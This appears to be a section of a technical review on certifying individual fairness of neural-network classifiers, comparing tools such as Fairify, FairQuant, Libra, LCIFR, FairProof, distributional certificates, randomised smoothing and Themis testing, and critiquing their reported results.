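Global proofs are slow because many units are on for some applicants and off for others. Several verifiers therefore divide the input space into small boxes, each with its own range for every feature, so that most units stay either on or off within a box. They search each box for a proof of fairness or an unfair pair, and leave it undecided if they find neither in time. The network is fair if every box is fair, and a single unfair pair in any box shows that it is unfair.

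Libra (Urban and colleagues), Fairify (Biswas and Rajan) and FairQuant (Kim and colleagues) all work this way. They check attribute-flip fairness, in which the two people differ only in the protected attribute. As long as a tool never cuts along that attribute, both people lie in the same box, and the tool can check each box separately. Fairify can also allow a tolerance on another feature, such as age, but then it doesn't cut along that feature either.

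### How a unit drops out of a box

The second credit score, 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 + 0.4·max(0, x1 + s − 1.5), has one ReLU unit. Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores 0.20 or above.

Interval arithmetic gives the range of a unit's weighted sum. The largest value uses the upper end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the lower end for each input with a negative weight. The smallest value uses the opposite ends. Over the whole input space, x1 + s − 1.5 ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the unit may be on or off.

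Splitting the input space at x1 = 0.5 gives two boxes. In the lower box, the sum runs from −1.5 to 0, so the unit outputs 0 for every applicant and can be deleted without changing any score. The remaining formula, 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2, does not contain s, which proves that the model is fair in this box. In the upper box, the sum runs from −1 to 0.5, so the unit cannot be deleted. An applicant there with x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.6 scores 0.17 with s = 0 and 0.25 with s = 1. Flipping s changes the decision, so the model is unfair in the upper box and therefore unfair overall.

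### Fairify: an exact check in each box

Fairify passes each box to a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). SMT extends problems like 3-SAT, whose variables are true or false, to include statements about numbers, such as "z ≥ 0". The solver picks a set of statements that would make the formula true, then checks whether they can all hold arithmetically. If they can't, it records the conflict and picks another set. Each ReLU unit adds a choice between two cases to the formula, because the unit is either on or off.

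Like the product network, the formula contains two copies of the original network, and any solution is an unfair pair within the box. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the box is fair. The encoding is exact, so both answers are reliable.

It is also slow. Biswas and Rajan first gave the solver 30 hours for each of 25 whole networks, and it finished only one. Cutting the input space into boxes helped only once they also removed units, because the solver otherwise had to analyze the full network for every box. For each box, Fairify computes the range of every unit, layer by layer, deletes units that are always off, and replaces those that are always on with plain weighted sums. Biswas and Rajan call this sound pruning, because the smaller network gives exactly the same output for every input in the box. In the eight networks trained on bank marketing data, this pruning removed between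 76% and 96% of the units on average.

Fairify then queries the solver about each remaining unit separately, giving it only the ranges of the previous layer's units. Biswas and Rajan write that this finds more inactive units. As they describe the step, it should find none, because interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of a single weighted sum over a box. The step could help only if it started from tighter ranges than the interval arithmetic did.

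If the solver finds no answer within a set time, Fairify tries heuristic pruning. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and lists the units that never turn on. It removes a listed unit if its values are also small compared with those of the active units. Such a unit may still turn on for some valid applicant, so the smaller network's output can differ from the original's. A proof of fairness therefore holds only for the smaller network, and an unfair pair found in that network counts against the original only if the original also treats the two people differently.

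Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy the pruned network instead of the original, and they report no loss of accuracy. An accuracy test would probably miss a rare disagreement between the two networks, but that doesn't matter if the pruned network is deployed. Since Fairify prunes each box separately, the developer would have to store a different network for every box with such a proof. The guarantee would still hold, because both members of a pair fall into the same box and so go through the same network.

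### No certificates for 25 networks

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks from earlier fairness research and from Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models. The networks have 9 to 300 hidden units and were trained on the Bank Marketing, German Credit and Adult datasets. The published results use age as the protected attribute for Bank Marketing, sex for German Credit and race for Adult. Fairify cut the three input spaces into 510, 201 and 16,000 boxes and worked through them in random order for 30 minutes per network. It spent up to 100 seconds of solver time on each box before trying heuristic pruning.

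Fairify refuted 19 networks, left 6 undecided and certified none. Zhang and Sun cite this result as a sign that verification rarely proves fairness. In a second run on the six undecided networks, with smaller boxes and an hour for each, Fairify refuted three more, bringing the totals to 22 refuted, 3 undecided and none certified.

Heuristic pruning does not undermine the first 19 refutations. Fairify used it in 182 of the 3,020 boxes it examined and reached a verdict in 48 of those 182. Each of the 19 networks has more refuted boxes than verdicts that needed heuristic pruning, so at least one unfair pair comes from a network equivalent to the original. The same is true of two of the three later refutations. For the third, an Adult network labelled AC12, all three refuted boxes could depend on heuristic pruning.

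The lack of certificates is mainly due to unfairness in the networks, not Fairify's limits. Kim and colleagues later ran FairQuant on the same 25 networks, with age as the protected attribute for the bank and German data and gender for Adult, and found unfair pairs in every one, so none could be certified as fair for those attributes. However, *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), which uses a MILP solver instead of an SMT solver, reports certifying two networks labelled BM4 and BM7. Either these labels refer to different networks or one of the tools is wrong.

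Networks classed as "refuted" vary widely in how much of the input space contains unfair pairs. Of the 201 boxes checked in each of two German Credit networks, Fairify found unfair pairs in 2 for GC4 and 195 for GC3. It proved GC4's other 199 boxes fair. Biswas and Rajan also ran queries about narrower groups, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, and again no network passed. We would expect this from ordinary training, because if the protected attribute has any influence on the score, it will usually tip the decision for somebody close to the cut-off.

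Fairify counts every combination of permitted values as a valid person, so the people in its unfair pairs may not exist. One pair that Biswas and Rajan report describes an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week. The region it comes from also lets ten education categories combine freely with a separate range of education levels. These two columns of the Adult data record the same fact, so some unfair pairs describe contradictory records.

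In half an hour on each Adult network, Fairify examined only 8 to 741 of the 16,000 boxes. The network AC7 took 132 seconds per box, and at that rate all 16,000 would take 24 days on the same computer. In another run on AC7, with more and smaller boxes, Fairify examined 21 boxes in about an hour, proving 15 fair and leaving 6 undecided. Zhang and Sun report this run as covering 21 of 16,000 boxes in 178 minutes, with 15 refuted, but in Fairify's own table 178 is the average number of seconds per box and the 15 boxes are listed as fair. Fairify can finish on easier networks, and Zhang and Sun used it to certify an untrained Adult network over all 16,000 boxes in 38 minutes.

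### Symbolic intervals

FairQuant relies on ranges instead of an SMT solver. As with support vector machines, plain interval arithmetic gives ranges that are too wide. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x1 between 0 and 8 and x2 between −1 and 1. One hidden unit receives x1 + 6·x2, the other receives x1 − 6·x2, and the network's output is 1 minus a tenth of each unit's output. Either unit can reach 14, so interval arithmetic puts the lowest possible output at −1.8. The true minimum is −0.6, because the units can't both reach 14 at once: the first does so only when x2 is 1, and the second only when x2 is −1.

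A symbolic interval keeps the bounds as formulas in the input features for as long as possible. If both units in the example are on, the x2 terms cancel, the formulas add up to 2·x1, and the false minimum disappears. The tool introduces error only at units that could be on or off depending on the input, where it relaxes the ReLU to the space between two linear formulas.

FairQuant does this calculation twice for each box, once for each value of the protected attribute, with the same symbols for all the other features. Kim and colleagues illustrate it with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience, and it accepts applicants whose output is above 0. Over the whole input space, the output for women lies between

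0.528·(interview) − 0.017·(experience) − 0.643 and 0.528·(interview) − 0.017·(experience),

which works out as a range from −0.2 to 2.64. For men the range is −0.8 to 2.37.

If both ranges were above 0, or both below, everyone in the box would get the same decision as their counterpart of the other gender. If one range were above 0 and the other below, flipping gender would change everyone's decision. Here both ranges include 0, so the box is undecided and FairQuant cuts it in two.

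FairQuant chooses the cut by estimating how strongly each feature can affect the output. It multiplies the steepest possible slope by the width of the feature's range, which gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so it cuts the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, both output ranges are above 0, so FairQuant certifies that box, which contains 12 of the 30 possible pairs, or 40% of the input space. It then cuts the other box and proves that the network treats everyone with a score of 3 fairly, which raises the certified share to 60%. Checking all 30 pairs by hand shows that the network treats 24 of them fairly, or 80%. The certified 60% is therefore a correct lower bound, and more cuts would raise it.

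FairQuant can certify a box only if everyone in it with the same gender gets the same decision, a limitation that Fairify's exact check does not share. Even if a network ignores gender completely, a box that contains both accepted and rejected applicants stays undecided, because the output ranges for both genders include 0. With continuous features, some boxes will lie across the decision boundary however often FairQuant cuts them, so it will certify less than 100% of the input space even for a perfectly fair classifier.

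One remedy is to bound the difference between the two copies directly, unit by unit. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for global robustness. When the bounds are too loose, its method splits the problem according to whether a unit receives a larger sum in the first copy or in the second, rather than whether the unit is on or off. In a network with no weight on gender, every difference between the copies is 0, so one pass would prove the whole input space fair. The method beat splitting on single units in tests on 817 problems from image recognition and aircraft collision avoidance. The tests did not include fairness data.

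### From a verdict to a percentage

FairQuant's main output is the percentage of the input space that it has proved fair. It also reports the percentage that it has proved unfair, counting a box as unfair only if flipping the protected attribute changes the network's decision for everyone in it. Fairify, by contrast, marks a box as refuted as soon as it finds one unfair pair, even if the network treats everyone else in the box fairly.

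Kim and colleagues compared the two tools on the 25 networks and on seven larger ones they trained on COMPAS data. Each tool had 30 minutes per network. The table shows a selection of the results. For Fairify, the percentage is the share of boxes it proved fair.

| Network (dataset) | Hidden units | Fairify: proved fair | Fairify: time | FairQuant: proved fair | FairQuant: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
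| BM-6 (Bank) | 18 | 69.41% | 12 min | 96.44% | 0.4 s |
| BM-4 (Bank) | 300 | 3.72% | 35 min | 87.03% | 71 s |
| GC-3 (German) | 9 | 2.98% | 8 min | 58.44% | 7 s |
| GC-1 (German) | 50 | 0% | 32 min | 32.67% | 10 s |
| GC-5 (German) | 124 | 0% | 30 min | 99.80% | 1 s |
| AC-9 (Adult) | 12 | 0.64% | 30 min | 91.13% | 4 s |
| AC-7 (Adult) | 124 | 0.01% | 30 min | 31.72% | 4 min |
| AC-5 (Adult) | 128 | 0% | 33 min | 19.12% | 4 min |
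| compas-7 (COMPAS) | 10,000 | 0% | out of memory | 97.59% | 101 s |

FairQuant was far faster on every network and never took more than about eight minutes. It found unfair pairs in all 32 networks, while Fairify found them in 20. The comparison of percentages is less balanced, because Fairify was not designed to measure them and stops analyzing a box once it finds an unfair pair. The tests also ran on a computer with 4 GB of memory, an eighth of what Biswas and Rajan used.

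The COMPAS results are weak evidence that these methods scale, because the input space was tiny. Kim and colleagues count two unfair pairs on one of these networks as 0.32% of all inputs, which means that there were only about 625 possible profiles apart from race. Running the network on each profile with both values of race, about 1,250 runs in total, would give the exact answer. The small input space also explains why FairQuant left nothing undecided on COMPAS.

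On the other 25 networks, FairQuant proved 0% of the input space unfair, although it found up to 71,012 unfair pairs in a single network. This happens because its stopping rules, which save time, leave unfair regions undecided. Once it has cut the input space 15 times to reach a box, it tests up to ten random people in the box. If it finds an unfair pair, it stops cutting and leaves the box undecided. It never makes more than 20 cuts to reach a box.

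### Libra: forwards and backwards

Libra can measure unfair regions directly. Urban and colleagues treat the network as a computer program and apply static analysis, which works out what a program can do without running it. The simplest version works backwards from the output "approved", calculating layer by layer the exact set of inputs that lead to it, and then does the same for "denied". It then drops the protected attribute from both sets. If the sets now overlap, the people in the overlap can get either decision, depending only on the protected attribute.

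For example, suppose a bank denies loans above 10,000 euros to people over 60 and approves all other loans. If we remove age from the inputs in each set, the "denied" set consists of all loan amounts above 10,000 euros, and the "approved" set contains loan amounts of every size. The two sets overlap above 10,000 euros, which is exactly where the decision depends on age.

The backward analysis is exact for ReLU networks, but it has to follow both branches of every unit that may be on or off, so its cost can double with each such unit. Libra therefore starts with a cheap forward pass. This uses ranges to find out which units are fixed in a box, and the box then goes one of four ways:

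- If only one decision is possible in the box, it is fair and needs no further work.
- If few enough units are still open, the box goes to the backward analysis.
- If too many are open, Libra cuts the box in half along an unprotected feature.
- If the box has already reached a minimum size, Libra sets it aside.

The user chooses the minimum size and the number of open units to allow. Urban and colleagues show the procedure on a network with four hidden units that decides on loans from the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. They allow two open units and a minimum width of 0.25. All four units are open in the whole input space, so Libra cuts the amount at 0.5. The lower half has only one open unit, so Libra passes it to the backward analysis. The upper half still has four, so Libra cuts it at 0.75. The part from 0.5 to 0.75 has two open units and also goes to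 the backward analysis. The part above 0.75 has too many open units and is too small to cut again, so Libra leaves it unexamined. The backward analysis proves the lower half fair and finds that age affects decisions for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75. In total, 54% of the input space is fair, 21% is biased and 25% is unexamined.

Because the boxes are independent, Libra can spread them over many processors. It also groups boxes with compatible sets of fixed units, so that one backward analysis covers the whole group. Libra ran 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast on average with 12 processor cores as with 4, depending on the type of ranges used in the forward pass.

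Urban and colleagues tested whether Libra finds bias that they had planted. They first built a version of the German Credit data in which no two people who differed only in age had different outcomes. In a second version, they gave bad ratings to some people aged 60 and over who asked for more than 1,000 euros. They trained eight networks on each version. For loans above 1,000 euros, the median biased share of the input space was about 7% for networks trained on the first version and 23% for those trained on the second, so Libra clearly detected the planted bias. The 7% also shows that a network can learn to treat people of different ages differently even when its training data contain no example of this.

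### Why the cost grows with the number of features

The number of boxes multiplies with every feature, as the number of partitions does in Khedr and Shoukry's method. Dividing each of the 12 unprotected features of the Adult data into ten ranges makes 10¹² boxes, and checking one per millisecond would take more than 30 years. FairQuant's limit of 20 cuts produces at most about a million boxes. If the cuts are spread evenly, each feature gets fewer than two, so a typical box still spans at least a quarter of the range of most features, and many units are still open in it. Cutting only where necessary, as FairQuant and Libra do, can save effort, but a decision boundary that depends on many features still passes through a great many boxes.

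Libra's results on Adult networks show the effect. Urban and colleagues ran Libra on the whole input space and on progressively narrower groups, with a limit of 13 hours. The table gives the share of each group that Libra finished examining with one of its three types of ranges. The middle group is white people aged 53 or younger, and the narrowest is those who are also single and do blue-collar work in the private sector.

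| Hidden units | Whole input space | 8.3% of it | 0.009% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% in 1.5 h | 100% in 18 min | 100% in 3 min |
| 80 | 61.4% in 10.4 h | 95.5%, time ran out | 99.96% in 3 min |
| 320 | 24.3% in 9.7 h | 88.3% in 1.6 h | 99.94% in 4 min |
| 1,280 | time ran out | time ran out | 99.95% in 25 min |

Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the input space matters more than the size of the network. The figures support this, but in the two largest networks, each box that Libra finished had only one possible decision, so the backward analysis had nothing to analyze. The results show that Libra can quickly confirm that a large network gives everyone in a narrow group the same answer, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform if the network approved some people in the group and rejected others.

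### What a partial percentage means

A result such as "58% proved fair" guarantees that changing the protected attribute never changes the decision for anyone whose record lies in one of the certified boxes. A developer can look up which boxes are certified to see which kinds of applicant the guarantee covers.

The figure does not mean that the network treats the other 42% unfairly. For the Adult network AC-5, FairQuant certified 19% of the input space as fair and 0% as unfair. It also found 71,012 unfair pairs, which show that the problem is widespread, but the true share of inputs treated fairly could be almost anywhere above 19%. A network with a higher certified percentage is therefore not necessarily fairer than another, because its boxes may have been easier to settle.

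The certified 58% is a share of the input space, not of applicants. Like Khedr and Shoukry's certified share, it weights every part of that space equally by default. The German Credit input space contains more than 435 trillion possible people, while the dataset describes 1,000, so the certified portion could include nearly all real applicants or hardly any.

Even the equal weighting depends on how one measures the size of a box. In the hiring example, Kim and colleagues count people, so the box with interview scores of 4 and 5 makes up 40% of the input space. Their printed algorithm instead multiplies the widths of the ranges. The range from 4 to 5 is a quarter as wide as the range from 1 to 5, so the same box would make up 25%.

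Some of the highest certified percentages may come from networks that give almost everyone the same answer. GC-5, with 99.80% certified, classifies 69% of its test cases correctly. About 70% of the people in the German Credit data are good risks, so approving everyone would be about as accurate. The bank networks, with 84% to 96% certified, are correct 88% to 90% of the time, but predicting that every client would turn down the bank's offer would be correct for about 88% of the clients in the data.

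## Certificates for single people and for distributions

Shares of the input space count every possible person, including many who will never apply for anything. A local certificate covers one real applicant and everyone similar to them. It proves much less than a global certificate but takes far less computation.

A verifier that checks fairness for one fixed person needs only one copy of the network. It can use the fast methods built for adversarial robustness, as long as they allow the protected attribute to take any value.

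### An encoder and a classifier

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) introduces LCIFR, a tool that divides the work among three parties. A data regulator defines who counts as similar. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a new list of numbers and is trained to give similar people similar lists. A data consumer, such as a team predicting credit risk, trains a classifier on those lists.

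The regulator writes the similarity rule as a logical formula. One rule requires two people to match on every categorical feature except race and allows their numerical features to differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which is about four years for age in the Adult data. Another counts two law students of different racial groups as similar if their grades give them nearly the same rank within their own groups.

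Certifying an applicant takes two steps:

1. The producer runs the encoder on the applicant's record to get a list z. A MILP then finds the radius r, the most that any number in the list can change if a similar person takes the applicant's place.
2. The consumer receives only z and r, and tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label to every list whose numbers are all within r of those in z.

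If the proof succeeds, everyone similar to the applicant gets the same decision. The consumer needs neither the similarity rule nor the applicant's record.

Suppose the encoder reduces each applicant to the first credit score, 0.5·x1 − 0.3·x2 + 0.05·s, and the classifier approves scores of 0.20 or more. Two applicants are similar if they differ by at most 0.1 on x1 and on x2, whatever their values of s. An applicant with x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0 and s = 1 has a score of z = 0.40. The largest change is a drop of 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.05, so r = 0.13. The classifier approves every score from 0.27 to 0.53, which certifies this applicant. The range is a sound relaxation but wider than necessary, since no similar applicant scores above 0.45.

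The table gives the percentage of test cases that Ruoss and colleagues certified, first with ordinary training and then with theirs. In the flip test, similar people may differ only in the named attribute. The other test also allows differences within the tolerance of 0.3 standard deviations.

| Dataset (free attribute) | Flip, ordinary | Flip, LCIFR | Tolerance, ordinary | Tolerance, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
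| Adult (sex) | 79.9 | 100 | 47.5 | 97.6 |
| COMPAS (race) | 90.9 | 100 | 30.9 | 75.6 |
| Crime (US state) | 78.3 | 100 | 6.2 | 63.3 |
| German Credit (sex) | 88.5 | 100 | 68.0 | 95.5 |
| Health (age and sex) | 64.1 | 99.8 | 24.7 | 97.3 |
| Law School (race and sex) | 25.6 | 51.1 | 11.6 | 28.9 |

Most of these encoders had one hidden layer of 20 units, and the classifier was a logistic regression. A certificate took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. With 200 hidden units, an exact solver certified 92.6% of the Adult test set under a tolerance rule, taking 32 seconds per person. A linear relaxation took about one second per person and still certified 91.4%.

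As with the global methods, a useless model can have a high certified share. The German Credit model with 95.5% certified had a balanced accuracy of 49.8%, which is no better than guessing.

The consumer also has to trust the producer, because a radius that is too small leads to false certificates. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the approach fails if the producer ignores the similarity rule or deliberately learns a discriminatory representation.

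Nobody can write a sensible similarity rule for photographs in terms of pixels. In *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) instead define similar people through the internal variables of a generative image model, and report raising certified fairness by up to 90%. Their guarantees are statistical because they rely on randomised smoothing, described below.

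### When everyone in the dataset has a certificate

LCIFR certified every test case on four datasets in the flip test, but those models may still be globally unfair. Each certificate covers one record with either sex entered, so a record with a slightly different loan amount needs its own certificate. The German Credit test set has only 200 people, a tiny part of the input space.

A tolerance makes each certificate cover more people, but it doesn't certify those people themselves. In the credit example, the certified applicant is similar to one with x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.1 and s = 0, who scores 0.27 and also gets a loan. That second applicant is similar to a third, with x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.2 and s = 0, who scores 0.19 and gets rejected. The second and third applicants are an unfair pair that the certificate doesn't cover. Enlarging the tolerance until the neighbourhoods cover the whole space isn't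 a practical solution, because robustness verifiers rarely succeed with large distances, as Zhang and Sun note.

A fully certified test set supports a statistical claim. If the 200 people are a random sample that was not used in training, one can be 95% confident that at least 98.5% of applicants from the same population would get a certificate. For the 15,060 people in the Adult test set, the figure is 99.98%.

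The share of real people certified is often closer to what a lender wants to know than the share of the input space, and the two can differ widely. Khedr and Shoukry found only 1.77% of partitions fair in an ordinary Adult network under a flip test, while Ruoss and colleagues certified 79.9% of real people for theirs. The networks differ, and the protected attributes may too, but much of the gap is probably because one figure is a percentage of partitions and the other a percentage of people.

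### FairProof: a certificate without the weights

An applicant can't inspect a bank's model and has little reason to trust a certificate that the bank computed. In *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the bank sends each applicant a decision, a certificate and a proof that the certificate is correct, while keeping the model's weights secret.

The certificate is a distance. Everyone within that distance of the applicant on the non-sensitive features should get the same decision as the applicant, whatever their sensitive attributes. For each combination of sensitive values, the system looks for the nearest point where the decision changes. It then reports the smallest distance from the applicant to any of these points.

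The search uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions with flat sides:

1. Start in the region that contains the applicant and compute the distance to each side.
2. Take the nearest side not yet examined.
3. If the decision changes at that side, stop and report its distance.
4. Otherwise cross into the neighbouring region, add its sides to the list and go back to step 2.

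Crossing a side of a region switches exactly one ReLU unit on or off, so the next region is easy to compute. There are exponentially many regions, but the search visits only those near the applicant.

Finding the exact distance to a side requires an optimisation solver, and proving the solver's work cryptographically would take a lot of computation. Yadav and colleagues instead use the distance to the infinite plane that contains the side, which takes only simple arithmetic. This is never larger than the distance to the side, so the reported distance may be too small but not too large. For example, if a side runs from (3, 1) to (3, 2) and the applicant is at (0, 0), the side is 3.16 away and the plane is 3 away.

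However, the printed algorithm never checks that the applicant gets the same decision under each sensitive value. Suppose a bank approves applicants when x1 + s is at least 1, with s either 0 or 1. An applicant with x1 = 0.5 is approved if s = 1 and rejected if s = 0. The decision changes at x1 = 0 when s = 1, and at x1 = 1 when s = 0. Both distances are 0.5, so the algorithm returns 0.5, even though flipping s alone changes the decision. To fix this, the bank only has to run the network once per sensitive value and prove that the decisions match.

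Before using the model, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string that ties the bank to one set of weights without revealing them. For each applicant, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation on secret data was correct and discloses almost nothing else. The proof covers the starting region, the distances, the order in which the search processed the sides, each crossing and the final change of decision. It also shows that the decision came from the committed weights, so the bank can't secretly use a different model for some customers. An observer learns the network's architecture and how many sides the search examined.

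The networks had only two hidden layers and 6 to 10 hidden units in total. Generating a proof took 1.2 to 4.9 minutes per applicant on average, after a one-off preparation of 0.7 to 3.6 minutes. Checking a proof took seconds. Yadav and colleagues concede that the search may become infeasible for very large models, and suggest verifying only the final layers.

It is also hard to say what distance is large enough. The decision boundary causes the same problem here as it does for the tolerances in global tests, because even a model that ignores sex completely gives a tiny distance to anyone close to the cut-off. Yadav and colleagues found larger distances for networks trained with regularisation, which they label "fair", than for networks trained without it. But regularisation makes a network's output smoother overall, so the larger distances could arise without any reduction in discrimination.

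Later zero-knowledge systems handle far larger networks but prove group fairness. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) audits a sample of a provider's past answers, taking under ten seconds per answer for a network with 42.5 million parameters. The paper gives the size of FairProof's largest network as 130 parameters. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the difference in approval rates between groups using the network's weights and some summary statistics about the population. It proves this bound for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

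FairZK's proofs include the spectral norm of weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU network, multiplying these norms across layers gives an upper bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, so the same techniques could in principle support a global certificate of individual fairness. This bound is usually very loose, and FairZK doesn't use it for this purpose.

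### Average unfairness over nearby populations

A fairness result for one population may not hold when a lender moves into a new region. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) therefore bounds a model's average unfairness in every population close to the observed one. A person's unfairness here is the largest difference between the model's output for them and its output for anyone within epsilon of them.

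They measure closeness between populations by the Wasserstein distance, which generalises the earthmover distance that Dwork and colleagues used. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, define it for two distributions P and Q as

W(P, Q) = min (E[c(z, z′)^q])^(1/q)

where c is the cost of moving a person from z to z′, and the minimum is over all ways of rearranging P into Q. The Wasserstein ball of radius γ contains every distribution within distance γ of the data. With 1,000 people, q = 1 and γ = 0.1, the total budget is 100 units of movement. Everybody may move by 0.1, or 100 people may move by 1 while the rest stay put.

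Bounding the average requires a fast local bound for each person. Like Benussi and colleagues, Wicker and colleagues replace the ellipsoid of a Mahalanobis metric with a box, but they keep its sides parallel to the feature axes so that they can use interval arithmetic instead of a MILP. Computing the output range for the box takes about as long as running the network twice, and the width of that range bounds the difference in output between any two people in the box.

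The box makes the bound looser. If two features have the same scale and a correlation of 0.9, two corners of the upright box are about 4.5 times as far from the centre as similarity allows. In ten dimensions, the ellipsoid fills only 0.25% of even a perfectly aligned box.

The printed formulas may also define the wrong box. Wicker and colleagues want to ignore differences along directions that predict gender, so the box should be unlimited in those directions. But they combine a matrix that is zero along those directions with a formula that makes the box wider where the matrix is larger. If only one feature predicts gender, the printed box has zero width along that feature, so it holds this proxy for gender fixed instead of letting it vary. The experiments may have used a different calculation, but anyone who implements the printed formulas would miss the most important pairs.

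To extend the bound to the ball, suppose a person moves by r and then has a neighbour within epsilon. If the same metric measures both steps, both people are within epsilon + r of the original position, so the output range over a box of that size bounds their difference. The last step is to divide the movement budget among the people in the data to maximise the average bound, and the result is a certificate only if it is the true maximum.

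A step-by-step search can stop short of the maximum, at a point where no small transfer of budget helps but a large one would. Wicker and colleagues argue that the search will reach the maximum because each person's bound can only rise with the distance moved, but that condition isn't sufficient. They compared the search with a separate numerical method in 15 cases, where a typical value was about 0.3. The search gave a lower value in six cases, by up to 0.033, so its result was not always an upper bound.

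A duality theorem that Ehyaei and colleagues use for group fairness offers a way round this. For q = 1, let uᵢ(t) be the bound for person i over a box of size t. Then, for any λ of zero or more,

λγ + (1/n) Σ maxᵣ [uᵢ(epsilon + r) − λr]

is at least the average unfairness of every distribution in the ball. A poor choice of λ makes the bound looser but never wrong, and each maximum involves a single number r.

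The published bounds vary greatly with training. Wicker and colleagues tested networks with two layers of 256 units on three tasks from US census data, with γ = 0.1. For networks trained normally without the gender column, the bounds were 0.999 or 1.000, which is uninformative because the largest possible value is 1. Adding the bound to the training objective lowered them to between 0.042 and 0.071.

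By Wicker and colleagues' formula, a sample of 1,000 people leaves a margin of sampling error of about 0.043 at 95% confidence, which is as large as the lowest bound. An average of 0.05 could mean that one person in 20 faces the largest possible difference and everyone else faces none. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect any particular individual, and it gives little weight to people unlike those in the data.

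Wicker and colleagues report training networks with up to 4,096 hidden units in under an hour on a laptop, far beyond the few dozen units they consider the limit of global methods. But their bounds loosen as networks grow. Even for a network with two layers of 16 units, the gap between the upper and lower bounds grew to almost a factor of ten as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

They also trained models on Californian data and applied them to other states. The lower bound closely followed the worst unfairness they measured, and the upper bound was higher but still informative for the specially trained networks. They set γ at the upper quartile of the distances between states, so about a quarter of the pairs were too far apart for the certificate to cover.

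### Smoothing the model

A developer who is willing to change the model can easily get a guarantee for every pair. Yeom and Fredrikson do this with randomised smoothing, a technique from adversarial robustness. The smoothed model outputs the probability that the original network assigns each label when random noise is added to an applicant's features. If 70% of an applicant's noisy copies would get a loan, the output for getting a loan is 0.70.

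The noisy copies of two similar applicants have heavily overlapping distributions, so the applicants' outputs must be close. With one feature and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the worst case is a network that switches from rejection to approval at a single cut-off. Moving an applicant by g then changes the probability of approval by at most g times the peak of the bell curve, which is 1/(σ√(2π)). Setting σ = 1/√(2πw) makes the peak √w, so the change is at most √w·g, which is the distance between the two applicants under an l_2 metric with weight w.

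Yeom and Fredrikson prove this for any number of features and any network that outputs one of two labels. Laplace noise gives the same result for every weighted l_p metric. The smoothed model thus satisfies the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues for all pairs, however large the network, so no verifier is needed.

The noise can be very large. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, and the results of applicants 0.1 apart on it may differ by at most five percentage points. Then σ has to be 0.80. A protected attribute with weight zero would need infinite noise, so in practice the developer has to remove it from the inputs.

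The guarantee covers neither the original network nor hard decisions based on the smoothed one, because the Lipschitz condition relies on randomised outcomes. To keep the guarantee, the bank would have to approve each applicant at random, with the probability given by the smoothed network.

Nobody can compute the smoothed output exactly either, so Yeom and Fredrikson estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies per applicant. For any given pair, the probability that the difference in estimated outputs exceeds the permitted distance by more than 0.01 is at most 0.00018. This bound applies to each pair separately, so across millions of pairs some may well exceed the limit. Wicker and colleagues call guarantees from smoothing statistical and much weaker than those from MILPs. That description fits the sampled version, but the ideal smoothed model has a global property that one could rarely prove with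 a MILP for a network of this size.

Yeom and Fredrikson smoothed networks with two layers of 128 units on four datasets. With Gaussian noise, the smoothed networks roughly matched or beat logistic regression. On three of the datasets, though, the original network's accuracy was within 1.5% of logistic regression's, so the network had little advantage for smoothing to remove. On the fourth, a dataset of brain recordings, the original network detected epileptic seizures with 96.6% accuracy, against 82.2% for logistic regression, and smoothing reduced accuracy by at most 0.2% under the l_1 and l_2 metrics. The only evidence that smoothing preserves a large advantage therefore comes from a task in which fairness between people is hardly an issue.

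## Sampling and search for unfair pairs

When a network is too large for a verifier, an auditor can run it on many profiles and look for decisions that depend on the protected attribute. This testing can't prove that a network is fair, but any unfair pair it finds is genuine as long as both profiles are valid. The simplest tests don't need access to the network's weights.

### Random testing

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that estimates how many possible people would get a different decision if, for example, only their race changed. The user supplies the program, a description of valid inputs, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then works as follows:

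1. Draw a person at random, with every permitted value of each feature equally likely.
2. Run the program on this person and on otherwise identical people of other races, until a decision changes or no race is left.
3. Count the person if a decision changed.
4. After a minimum number r of people, compute the share p counted so far and its margin of error, z·√(p(1 − p)/r), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Stop once the margin is small enough.

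If race affects the decision for 13% of possible people, Themis must sample about 4,300 of them to estimate that share to within one percentage point. This sample size doesn't grow with the number of features, unlike the computation needed for a proof.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs that make financial decisions, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. Some of these 12 still discriminated, at worst against 98% of one part of the input space.

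They also prove a link to group fairness. If a model approves 65% of all possible purple applicants and 23% of all possible green ones, race must change the decision for at least 42% of possible applicants. The argument holds only if both rates are computed over the whole input space, not just over a bank's real customers, whose race may be correlated with income or savings.

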